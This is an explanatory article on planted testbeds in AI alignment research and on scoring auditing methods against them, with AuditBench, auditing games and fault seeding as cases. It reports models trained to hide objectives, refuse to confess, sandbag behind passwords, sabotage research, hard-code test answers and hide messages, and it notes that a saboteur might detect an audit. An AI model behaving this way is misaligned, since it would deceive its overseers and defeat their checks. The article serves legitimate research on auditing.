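# Which alignment claims planted testbeds can score and which they cannot

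## What is a planted testbed, and what kinds of claim can be put to it?

A planted testbed is a language model, or a collection of them, that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known property, such as a hidden bias, a secret, a false belief or a bad habit. The researchers then give the model to people who don't know what was planted, or run an automated method on it, and compare the result with what they planted. Planted testbeds are used in AI alignment, the field concerned with whether AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

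Researchers plant properties in models so that they can check an examiner's findings against a known answer, which is usually unavailable when a property arose by accident. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a paper on whether training a model to be consistent makes its faults better or worse, uses planted faults because the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown and confounding variables are hard to control. Deception makes the truth even harder to establish. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post in which researchers at Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models) proposed the approach, points out that a model very good at deceiving will get past the checks, so its examiners never learn that they missed anything. The post therefore recommends starting with models designed to be deceptive.

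### How a property gets into a model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further in a similar way on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Most uses of fine-tuning are mundane, such as adapting a general model to medical work.

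A model organism is a model in which researchers have planted a property by fine-tuning, so that they can study it. The term comes from biology, where laboratories study mice and fruit flies partly to learn about other animals. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) spells out the assumption behind the term, which is that the organisms represent deployed models well enough for findings about them to carry over.

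Researchers commonly plant a behaviour in one of two ways. They fine-tune the model either on example conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour or on documents that describe it, such as invented reports about an assistant that has it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, used both methods. For each behaviour, the conversation method used 6,000 chats, half of them demonstrations and half ordinary exchanges that kept the model normal on most other inputs. The document method used 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which testers had observed the behaviour in a made-up assistant called PRISM-4. The trained model then displayed the behaviour when a prompt identified it as PRISM-4.

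The second recipe can change a model's behaviour even though the model never sees that behaviour performed. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking, which means earning a high score while violating the intent of the request, but did not demonstrate it. In one of their most capable models, documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking raised the rate from 4.7% to 9.1%, and documents in which Claude never did it lowered the rate to 3.5%. These shifts are modest, and the team presented the work as preliminary.

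Planting can also fail. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that training on synthetic documents often, but not always, implants what they count as a genuine belief. Researchers therefore have to check that the planting worked before they use the model to score a method. The basic check is to run prompts that should elicit the behaviour and compare how often it appears in the trained and untrained models. Where the behaviour should appear only under some condition, Wang and colleagues measure the share of prompts on which the model shows it, both with the trigger present ($r$) and with the trigger removed ($r_c$). A successful planting has a high $r$ and a low $r_c$. If both are high, the model has learned to show the behaviour whether or not the trigger is present.

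### Four claims about a flattering model

In an invented example, a team fine-tunes a model, Model A, to flatter its users. It praises weak essays and tells every would-be founder that their business plan is brilliant. The team also keeps a copy of the model without this training. Another company built Model B and is about to sell it, and nobody has planted anything in it. A researcher who works on alignment methods might want to make four different claims about these models.

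**Detection.** The researcher claims that a method for uncovering hidden habits finds flattery when it is present. In its simplest form, this is an existence claim: the method can find such a habit. To test it, the researcher examines Model A without being told what is in it and reports that it flatters, and the team checks the report against the answer key. One correct find establishes the claim, and later failures on other models do not undo it. Measuring how often the method succeeds takes many planted models. Recall is the share of planted properties that the method finds. The false alarm rate is the share of models without the property that the method reports as having it. Both are needed because a method that reported flattery in every model would have perfect recall and be useless.

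Researchers often run such a test as an auditing game, in which one team plants a property and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Anthropic ran one in which four teams investigated a model that colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden objective.

**Removal.** The researcher now retrains Model A until the compliments stop, and claims that the flattery is gone. That claim is false if anything brings the flattery back, such as a reworded request, a different language, a long conversation with a needy user, or a small amount of further training. The retraining may only have hidden the habit, so that the model withholds praise in the kind of conversation the researcher used but still flatters users in others.

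After the removal, the team compares Model A with the reference model, the copy that never learned to flatter. In a relearning test, the team gives both models the same brief training on flattering replies. If Model A learns to flatter faster than the reference model, that is evidence that the removal was incomplete.

**Prediction.** Suppose instead that Model A has not been trained yet. The researcher predicts in writing that teaching it to praise bad essays will also make it agree with users' arithmetic mistakes, but will not change how often it refuses dangerous requests. A change in one trait caused by training on another is called spillover. The team then trains the model and measures both behaviors to check the prediction. The date of the prediction matters because anyone can explain a spillover after seeing it.

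Emergent misalignment was a surprise of this kind. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as risky financial advice, can make it misbehave broadly. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a survey of experts before the finding was published showed that it was highly unexpected. The survey is useful because it recorded the experts' expectations before they knew the result.

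**Absence.** Model B is about to go on sale, and the researcher examines it, finds no flattery and clears it. The researcher is claiming that Model B would not flatter any customer in any conversation. One flattering habit found later would refute this claim, but a thousand replies without flattery would not prove it, because other conversations remain untested. A removal claim is also universal, but the team knows what it put into Model A, how it did so, and what an untouched copy looks like. It has none of this information for Model B. The claim can also be broadened from "this model does not flatter" to "this model has no harmful hidden habits", and then the researcher cannot list what to look for.

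A little notation makes the difference in shape visible. Let $F(m,x)$ mean that model $m$ flatters in situation $x$. A find in Model A has the form

$$\exists x\; F(A,x),$$

and clearing Model B has the form

$$\forall x\; \neg F(B,x).$$

A claim of removal also has the second form, but it is about the retrained Model A, and the situations include brief further training. A prediction has the form "if the team trains on this data, that measurement will change by roughly this much." Ordinary language models compliment people now and then, so in practice $F$ needs a threshold rate, such as flattering clearly more often than a comparable untrained model. The team should choose this threshold before looking at the results.

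### Conditions for a fair score

A score on any of these claims means little unless the answer is known independently of the method, the claim implies an observable result, and the test cases resemble the cases the claim is about.

The main strength of planting is that it provides labels independent of the detector being tested. If the researcher's own detector decided which models count as flatterers, its recall would be 100% by construction. Model A can instead be labeled from its recorded training data, which does not depend on the detector. But the record covers only what the team planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the quirks their base model already had, so an investigator may find a real problem that is not on the answer key. The people running the game then have to decide whether to count it as an error.

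A testbed can only score claims about observable results. "Model A no longer wants to please people" would have to be restated as something like "Model A praises deliberately bad poems no more often than the reference model does, over 500 poems." Claims about motives are especially hard to score because two models can give the same reply for different reasons. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* suggests a partial solution, a secret scratchpad in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers remove the scratchpad text before scoring the answer, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to make its reasoning look innocent, and they can read the reasoning afterwards.

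Resemblance is the hardest of the three to secure, partly because it is hard to decide what should resemble what. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) offers one usable rule. The paper studies automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and report alignment experiments with little human help. Its held-out tests, which the agents do not train on, must probe the same mechanism as the tests they do train on, but with a different distribution of material. A model that lies under pressure and a model that lies because its instructions say so are both deceptive, but the mechanisms differ, so fixing one may not fix the other. Flattery probably also has more than one mechanism. Praising a bad poem and accepting a wrong sum may have separate causes, and if they do, a test on poems supports a claim about stories better than a claim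 about arithmetic.

The organism also has to resemble a model that somebody might deploy. Besides the planted behaviour, Wang and colleagues ask that the organism keep the general abilities of the model it came from, and that its text and internal activity carry no obvious marks of the planting. In their example, two organisms with the same quirk about baking cakes showed it equally often, about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other fell into repeating itself. A team that checked only the quirk would have treated the two as equivalent subjects for an audit.

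How the behaviour arose also matters. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* sets out a scale of realism. At the bottom, researchers directly train or prompt a model to misbehave, which shows only that the behaviour is possible. Higher up, the behaviour appears under special circumstances that favour it, then under normal training, and at the top it appears even though developers trained against it. Model A is at the bottom of the scale. Its flattery is real enough to practise on, but it isn't evidence of how often flattery arises when nobody trains or prompts a model to flatter.

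### Where the known answer comes from

A known-answer testbed is a test whose correct answer is fixed and hidden from the method being tested. Planting is one way to get such an answer, and two others are common enough to need their own names.

Withheld labels are known answers that experimenters hide from the method being tested. For example, careful readers might sort a thousand replies from ordinary chatbots into flattering and sincere. The researcher then runs the method on the unlabeled replies and compares its classifications with the readers'. Because nothing is planted, the test material can come directly from the models the claim is about. However, labels exist only where people can judge reliably, and readers who can recognize flattery would struggle to sort models by hidden motive.

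A benchmark rubric is looser. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure, and a rubric is a written list of criteria that a grader, often another language model, applies to each response. The answer is only as definite as the criteria. Hu and colleagues measured reward hacking with criteria such as whether the model had used overly complex or pretentious language, and they note that a harmless model's responses could meet many of them. A flattery rubric with the criterion "the reply praises the user's work" would have the same defect, because it would penalise honest praise for a good poem.

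These sources mix in practice. In AuditBench the answer is planted, but the investigator submits ten guesses in ordinary prose and a language model decides whether any matches. Prediction tests depend even more on rubrics, since someone has to measure how much the behaviour changed. So when a result is based on a "known answer", it helps to ask which part was known and which part a grader supplied.

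### A score for a method, a decision about a model

These tests score methods, but a safety decision is about whether to release a particular model, in which nobody has planted anything, or trust it with some piece of work.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) explicitly uses results from a planted testbed to support a claim about real models. Anthropic uses Claude models to help build later ones, so it matters whether a current model might sabotage that work. The team trained three saboteurs from an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added two benign models. A human auditor, working with an automated auditing agent and not told which models were saboteurs, identified all five correctly within two hours. The team concludes that its audit would probably detect whether current Claude models were overt saboteurs.

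The result comes from five models for which the correct answers were known. Applying it to models for which they are unknown depends on how closely the two groups resemble each other. The resemblance supports the team's narrow claim fairly well, and the team is frank about its limits. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, while a real one might hide, or might recognise an audit and behave well until it was over. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch, but the benign models behaved worse than the versions of Claude on sale, which made them harder to tell from the saboteurs.

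*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment with no planted models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, for a tendency to sabotage safety research. The models worked as research assistants in simulated scenarios set inside an AI company. Nobody knew beforehand whether any of them were saboteurs, so if a model sabotages nothing in the scenarios, nobody can check whether a verdict of "safe" is right. Planted saboteurs could show how often the scenarios catch the kind of sabotage that someone planted. But the chance that GPT-5 is a saboteur also depends on how common saboteurs are among models like it. A testbed can't measure that, because its builders choose how many saboteurs to include, as the team behind the Anthropic game did when it built three among five models.

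## Can a testbed show that a method finds hidden properties?

Planting suits claims about detection better than it suits the other three kinds of claim. An auditor can often prove a finding without an answer key. For example, if the auditor reports that a model invents citations, anyone can ask the model for sources and look them up. But the auditor cannot list the properties they missed. With planted properties, the team that built the models knows how many there were to find, so it can calculate what share the method found.

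That share is the method's recall. A full score also needs the false alarm rate, which must be measured on models without the property. Two of the best-known tests, AuditBench and Anthropic's four-team auditing game, measure something close to recall but not false alarms.

### One objective and four teams

Marks and colleagues published the Anthropic game in March 2025. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking as a hidden objective, then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

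This is good evidence that people with auditing tools can uncover a concealed objective. But there was only one property to find, so three out of four measures how consistently different teams found it, not a recall of 75%. The game also could not measure false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, contrast it on this point with their own game, which allowed the model builders to add harmless models that might fool the auditors.

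Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, because a team can't play again once it knows the answer, and new teams of skilled auditors are scarce. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, therefore gave the same challenge to an AI agent with tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability (examining a model's internal activity). In one example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. Anthropic announced that the agent won 42% of the time. An agent doesn't retain the answer between runs, so researchers can test it on the same model many times with different tools. But the challenge still had only one planted objective to score the agent on.

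### AuditBench

AuditBench extends the idea to 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular settings. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests that it is generating training data. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in the two ways described earlier, through example conversations and through documents about the behaviour.

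The resulting models confessed their behaviour too often to make good targets. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any further training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. They therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models learned to imitate evasive answers, along with examples of the planted behaviour so that they would keep it. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) used the same kinds of example and also penalised confessions, and it made the models harder to audit. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gives the 56 models.

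The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. It can always chat with the target model and set the target's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 tool configurations it also has one extra tool. The agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the guesses with the description of the planted behaviour and counts the run as a success if any guess captures it. Vague guesses don't count. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target model with each configuration, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

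| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Any of those three techniques, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools all push the target out of its usual role as an assistant. In text completion, the target continues raw text with no chat formatting. In user sampling, which Marks and colleagues introduced, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target's reply and the target continues from there. "Scaffolded" means another model writes a batch of 20 or 100 varied prompts for the technique and returns all the results to the agent. Petri is an automated auditing program that tests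 a model in a range of scenarios. Honesty steering adds a pattern, which the researchers computed by comparing honest and dishonest answers, to the target's internal activity.

Success rates differed greatly between training methods. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with SFT, but only 22.2% of the time on conversation-trained models with KTO. On the latter, nine of the twelve tools did worse than no tool, and the best beat the default agent by only 2.1 percentage points. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two sets of document-trained models. Its overall average was 58.0%, so its average on the conversation-trained models must have been about 31%. Anyone who had tested it only on document-trained models would have thought the problem nearly solved. The pattern makes sense, because a model that learned its behaviour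 from documents is likely to reveal it when writing one.

The differences between behaviours are just as large. The default agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's results to read, it found deference in 41 runs and animal welfare in 37. Petri's average is slightly lower, but it is better for some behaviours and worse for others. On the model that praises Anthropic researchers, the default agent rarely succeeded, and the tools that read the model's internal activity did not help. Scaffolded user sampling found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version with SFT and in 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. When the target had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up the clue.

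Success depends heavily on the behaviour, so the 896 runs carry less information than 896 independent runs would. If the runs were independent, the default agent's 35.5% success rate would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the behaviour alone determined whether a run succeeded, the sample would in effect be 14 behaviours and the standard error would be about 13 points. The actual standard error is somewhere in between. Comparisons between tools are more reliable because every tool was tested on the same 14 behaviours, but a statement such as "this agent finds about a third of hidden behaviours" depends on which 14 the team chose.

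Some of the gap between training methods, 51.3% against 22.2%, may come from the strength of the planted behaviour and not from how well the model hides it. A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, however it was trained. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all 56 models showed their behaviour more than the untrained model did, but they planted every behaviour with the same learning rate and a single pass through the data. *The Model Organism Lottery*, a 2026 study of how training affects the detection of quirks, adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data so that different versions of a model would show a quirk about equally often. Detection with interpretability tools still depended strongly on the training method.

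### When a tool finds the evidence and the agent doesn't use it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigating agent. In one test, they ran a tool on a fixed set of prompts, gave all its output to a model in a single message, and asked the model for ten guesses. In another, a judge who knew the answer read each piece of output and decided whether it would have pointed an auditor toward that answer. Some tools did well on these tests but did not improve the agent's results. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap.

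Part of the explanation is that the agent neglected good tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could use plain text completion, it never did. For behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed in document-trained models, the agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. It also used prefilling badly, often supplying opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. Both versions use the same technique, so scaffolding helps mostly by ensuring that the technique is used thoroughly instead of leaving that decision to the agent.

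Other tools distracted the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as in default runs. In half of the runs with summaries, its questions pursued ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Honesty steering was worse, because steered models often admitted to misconduct they did not engage in, and the agent then investigated these false confessions.

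Even good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into labelled features, found features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model's enthusiasm growing over a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent interpreted it as sycophancy.

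The same thing happened in Anthropic's test with three saboteurs and two benign models. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations for each audit, and in its notes on individual conversations it almost always recognised the sabotage. But Treutlein and colleagues report that only one of the three saboteurs stood out in its overall summaries and average scores. The evidence on the other two was lost among many examples of more ordinary misbehaviour. The human auditor caught those two by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

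A detection score therefore measures a tool and its user together. Success shows that the combination works, but failure is harder to interpret, since the tool may have found nothing or the user may have failed to use what it found. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates interpretability tools in a similar way, measuring how much each tool improves an agent's results compared with the same agent working without it. That is the right measure for someone who plans to use that agent. It is less useful for deciding whether to abandon a tool, particularly when the agent is a small model, since Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

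### Why 58% is not a recall

AuditBench is the most thorough detection test of its kind, and its numbers are useful for comparing tools, but its 58.0% figure is not the chance that an audit catches a hidden behaviour.

Every target has a planted behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues assure the agent that there is one to find. Nobody can give that assurance in a real audit. They also encourage the agent to finish with close to the full number of guesses if the evidence supports them. The agent never has to decide whether a model has a hidden behaviour, and it would have little reason to submit an empty list for a model with nothing planted in it.

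Allowing ten guesses makes this worse, because wrong guesses aren't penalized. An investigator who had the list of 14 behaviours and named ten at random would succeed 71% of the time without speaking to the target, which is higher than any tool's score in the table. The agent doesn't get the list, but almost any alignment researcher would suspect flattery, self-promotion and deference to users, and the list is now public, so future models may have read it in training. A natural baseline is the score of an agent that submits ten guesses without access to the target. A developer who received ten guesses about every model, with at most one certain to be right, would also have to investigate the other nine.

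A method can also lose points for correctly reporting a property that nobody planted. While checking their models, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 records of the agent's investigations and found that in 20.3% of them the target kept writing after the end of its reply and made up the user's response. Almost all of these records came from models trained with KTO, because an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly had a user's message where the assistant's should have been. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst affected model, the share of replies with an invented user fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a test designed to provoke the fault.

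While the fault was there, an agent that correctly reported it would have been wrong according to the answer key. The corrected models have unplanted faults too. Some make up facts they could not know, such as the fictional PRISM-4's parameter count. Ignoring reports of these faults is reasonable if the score is meant to measure how well a tool finds the planted behaviour. But if it is meant to measure how well an auditor understands a model, somebody has to check those reports separately by trying to reproduce the faults.

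The lack of clean models matters even when a tool appears to work. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their replies. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. For each model, they also trained a control that behaved well regardless. They then tried ten attacks on every model, collecting 100 replies per attack. Five attacks used prefilling, and five asked the model to play a character other than an assistant. The attacks brought out bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in the models trained to misbehave and in the controls, so without the controls, those replies would have looked like successful detections.

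### A game with innocent models

Taylor and colleagues built false alarms into their game from the start. The game was about sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during testing. A developer who relies on those tests might then release a dangerous model, believing it harmless.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests, and a referee enforced the rules. To give the game a definite answer, the red team used passwords that the blue team did not know. A sandbagging model performed badly unless its input contained a particular password. With the password, it had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test, which showed that it had the ability but was not using it. A benign model could score no more than five points below the model it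 came from on any test in the game.

The red team could also give any of the models harmless peculiarities. Baobab, a benign model, and Oak, a sandbagger, both used too many double negatives, so the habit didn't help identify sandbaggers. Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look larger than it was. To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model, and give understandable evidence for its accusations.

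In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
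| Baobab | Benign, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with language switching | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model made to look large | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three benign models. It recommended deploying only Cedar, the sandbagger it had missed. In the second phase, it again caught one of two, though not the same one, and accused two of the three benign models. Taylor and colleagues note that the rules probably encouraged exaggerated probabilities, because the team could win only by giving probabilities of 90% or above. But the team also ranked the models poorly. In the first phase, any threshold low enough to catch Cedar would have led it to accuse every model.

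If the red team had submitted only Cedar and Oak, as in an AuditBench-style test, the blue team would have had a success rate of 50% in both phases. Nobody would have learned that the blue team found models without a hidden property more suspicious than one that had it.

The tool-to-agent gap appeared here too, with human investigators. In phase one, the team used probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes gave clearly raised readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also responded to Baobab's double negatives. The team did not trust them enough to rely on them, which led to Cedar's 25%.

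Training worked better. In phase two the blue team trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much its score on that test improved. Cedar's score rose enormously, which exposed it. The blue team ran out of time to try the method on Oak, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points. The method can also cast suspicion on honest models, because they too can learn from an example. Baobab, an honest model, improved by ten points on a set of difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to accuse it.

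The builders made the decoys hard on purpose. In an earlier trial game, with two sandbaggers and three benign models that had no distracting habits, the blue team caught one sandbagger, was moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the benign models. The sandbaggers in that game were also easier to catch. So a false alarm rate, like recall, depends on which models the builders chose. Treutlein and colleagues' results also depended on the choice of comparison model. Their automated auditor could have found all three saboteurs unaided if they had been compared with the commercial version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved better.

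With so few models, none of these fractions is a reliable estimate, and Taylor and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Catching one sandbagger out of two is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The game does show that a careful team with weeks to work can be confidently wrong about innocent models, which a test without innocent models could not have revealed.

### How to report a detection result

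A single success rate is too coarse for auditing research. The AuditBench results support Sheshadri and colleagues' recommendation to test tools on models trained in several ways, because nobody knows which of these models most resembles a future model with a real problem. Results also need to be separated by behaviour. A developer worried about hidden political loyalties learns little from an average raised by success at detecting flattery, which shows up in ordinary conversation. The useful result is a table showing recall for each behaviour under each training method, alongside the false alarm rate for the same tool, agent and accusation rule.

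The rule has to be set before the results are known. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the blue team stated a probability for each model, so readers can try other thresholds. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, the auditor gave every saboteur more than 97% and every benign model less than 50%, so any threshold between those values separates them perfectly. Readers can't check this with ten guesses that come without probabilities.

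Researchers should also say how much the investigator knew, and should score finding a behaviour when told what to look for separately from finding it without being told. Kane and colleagues' method, for example, trains a small random share of a model's adjustable parameters, often around 5%, on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour hidden in it learns to show it more readily than its control does. This separated all five of their planted models from the controls that the ten attacks had failed to distinguish, and it separated seven AuditBench models from the unmodified Qwen model. But the auditor must already suspect the behaviour to write the examples, whereas an AuditBench agent has to come up with the idea itself. Kane and colleagues also chose those seven models because they showed their behaviour clearly, so the result does not extend to models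 that show it more faintly.

The clean models should have harmless oddities and training similar to that of the planted ones, since otherwise a method could succeed just by detecting fine-tuning. There should also be far more of them. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor raised no false alarms on two benign models, but at the usual 95% confidence level that result is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 78%. To show that the rate is below 5%, an auditor would have to examine 59 clean models drawn from the same source without a false alarm. AuditBench contains about that many models, but all of them have something planted in them.

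## Do scores on planted properties carry over to properties nobody planted?

Even a full table of recall and false alarm rates describes only properties that researchers planted. To conclude anything about other properties, an auditor has to assume that planted and unplanted ones are about equally easy to find. Software engineers make the same assumption when they use fault seeding to estimate how many faults remain in a program.

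In fault seeding, an engineer secretly adds $S$ faults to a program, and testers then look for faults of any kind. They find $s$ of the planted faults and $n$ native ones, meaning faults that were already there. Their recall on the planted faults is $s/S$. If their recall on native faults is the same, then $n$ is that same share of the total number of native faults, $N$:

$$\frac{n}{N}=\frac{s}{S},\qquad\text{so}\qquad N=\frac{nS}{s}.$$

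Suppose the engineer plants 20 faults and the testers find 15 of them, along with 6 native faults. Their recall on the planted faults is 75%. If their recall on the native faults is also 75%, the program had 8 native faults, and 2 are left.

Now suppose native faults are only half as easy to find, so that the testers catch 37.5% of them. Then the same 6 faults imply a total of 16, with 10 left. The testers' results are identical in both cases, so the results can't show which case is the true one. If $k$ is the recall on native faults divided by the recall on planted ones, the estimate becomes

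$$N=\frac{nS}{ks}.$$

Planting more faults makes $s/S$ more precise, but it gives no information about $k$. Measuring $k$ requires native faults found by other means.

A testbed's $k$ also depends on the tool, because a quirk might be obvious in a language model's conversation but hard to see in its internal activity, or the reverse. A tool that beats another on planted properties could therefore lose to it on native ones.

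### Mutants and real faults

Software researchers have compared artificial faults with real ones for decades. Much of this work uses mutants, which are copies of a program that each contain one small, automatically generated change, such as a deleted statement or an altered comparison. In mutation testing, a developer runs a set of tests on many mutants and uses the share that the tests detect, called the mutation score, to measure how good the tests are.

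Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 real faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it. They counted the fault as coupled to mutants if adding that test also caught more mutants, which was true of 73% of the faults.

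For the other 95 faults, the added test caught no further mutants. The team judged that better rules for generating mutants could cover 32 of these faults, including one where a programmer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. It could not think of a suitable rule for the remaining 63.

Just and colleagues also found that sets of tests with higher mutation scores tended to detect more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the program each set ran. This supports using mutants to compare sets of tests, but not the fault-seeding estimate, which assumes that tests catch the same share of real faults as of planted ones. Tests that catch 75% of mutants may catch far more or far fewer than 75% of real faults, and the team says it does not interpret absolute mutation scores.

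Later studies found the same relationship in production systems at Google and in a larger collection of software projects, according to Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*. The relationship looks weaker under a stricter definition of coupling, which takes into account how many tests failed and why. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* used this definition to compare 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. About half of the real faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. One reason may be that real faults are more complicated. An analysis cited in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) found that a typical real fault involves more code than a mutant and is rarely equivalent to one.

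Faults planted by hand can bias scores in the other direction. Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated mutants resembled real faults, whereas hand-seeded faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) points out that hand-seeded faults can therefore make a set of tests look worse than it is. In the notation above, $k$ would be greater than 1. This could also happen with language models when researchers make a planted property hard to find, as Sheshadri and colleagues did by training the AuditBench models not to confess.

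Ahmed and colleagues extended the comparison to neural networks, though they studied small classifiers, not language models. They collected 86 real faults, such as mislabeled training data and badly chosen training settings, and generated mutants from the corrected versions. They made pre-training mutants by putting a fault into the data or the training code and then training the network. They made post-training mutants by altering a finished network directly, for example by shuffling some of its weights.

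To measure realism, they trained five copies of each network and recorded how often each test input exposed a fault, meaning that the faulty copy got it wrong and the correct network got it right. If $p_M(t)$ is the share of copies in which input $t$ exposes the mutant, and $p_F(t)$ is the share in which it exposes the real fault, the coupling strength is

$$\frac{\sum_t \min\big(p_M(t),\,p_F(t)\big)}{\sum_t p_M(t)}.$$

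Coupling strength is 1 if every input that exposes the mutant exposes the real fault at least as often, and 0 if no input exposes both. If a single input exposed the mutant in four copies out of five and the real fault in two, the coupling strength would be 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Pre-training mutants scored significantly higher than post-training ones, plausibly because a fault introduced before training can affect what the network learns, as most real faults do. But this more realistic method is much slower, because every mutant has to be trained from scratch.

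Some alignment researchers propose calibrating safety evaluations by mutation testing. To calibrate a test for flattery, they could train a series of models that flatter in anywhere from 5% to 50% of conversations, then record how often the test catches each one. The resulting curve would show the weakest flattery that the test reliably detects, which is more informative than a single recall figure, but it would still describe only planted flattery. Just and colleagues could compare mutants with real faults because version histories had preserved hundreds of those faults and their fixes. The main studies of model organisms have no such collection of naturally occurring faults, so researchers test less directly, by varying how a property gets into a model and measuring how much a tool's score changes.

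### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a single topic can change its internal activity even on text unrelated to that topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed this with 33 model organisms in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, recorded both models' activity over the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the two.

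The average difference often revealed what the organism had learned. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the team translated the difference into words and got "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the team amplified the difference while the same model was answering a request for a clean joke, the model promoted high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an auditing agent built on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the two models. It identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with fifty prompts. Both agents identified the details less often, with the first scoring at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the organisms and the chat-only agent on 1%.

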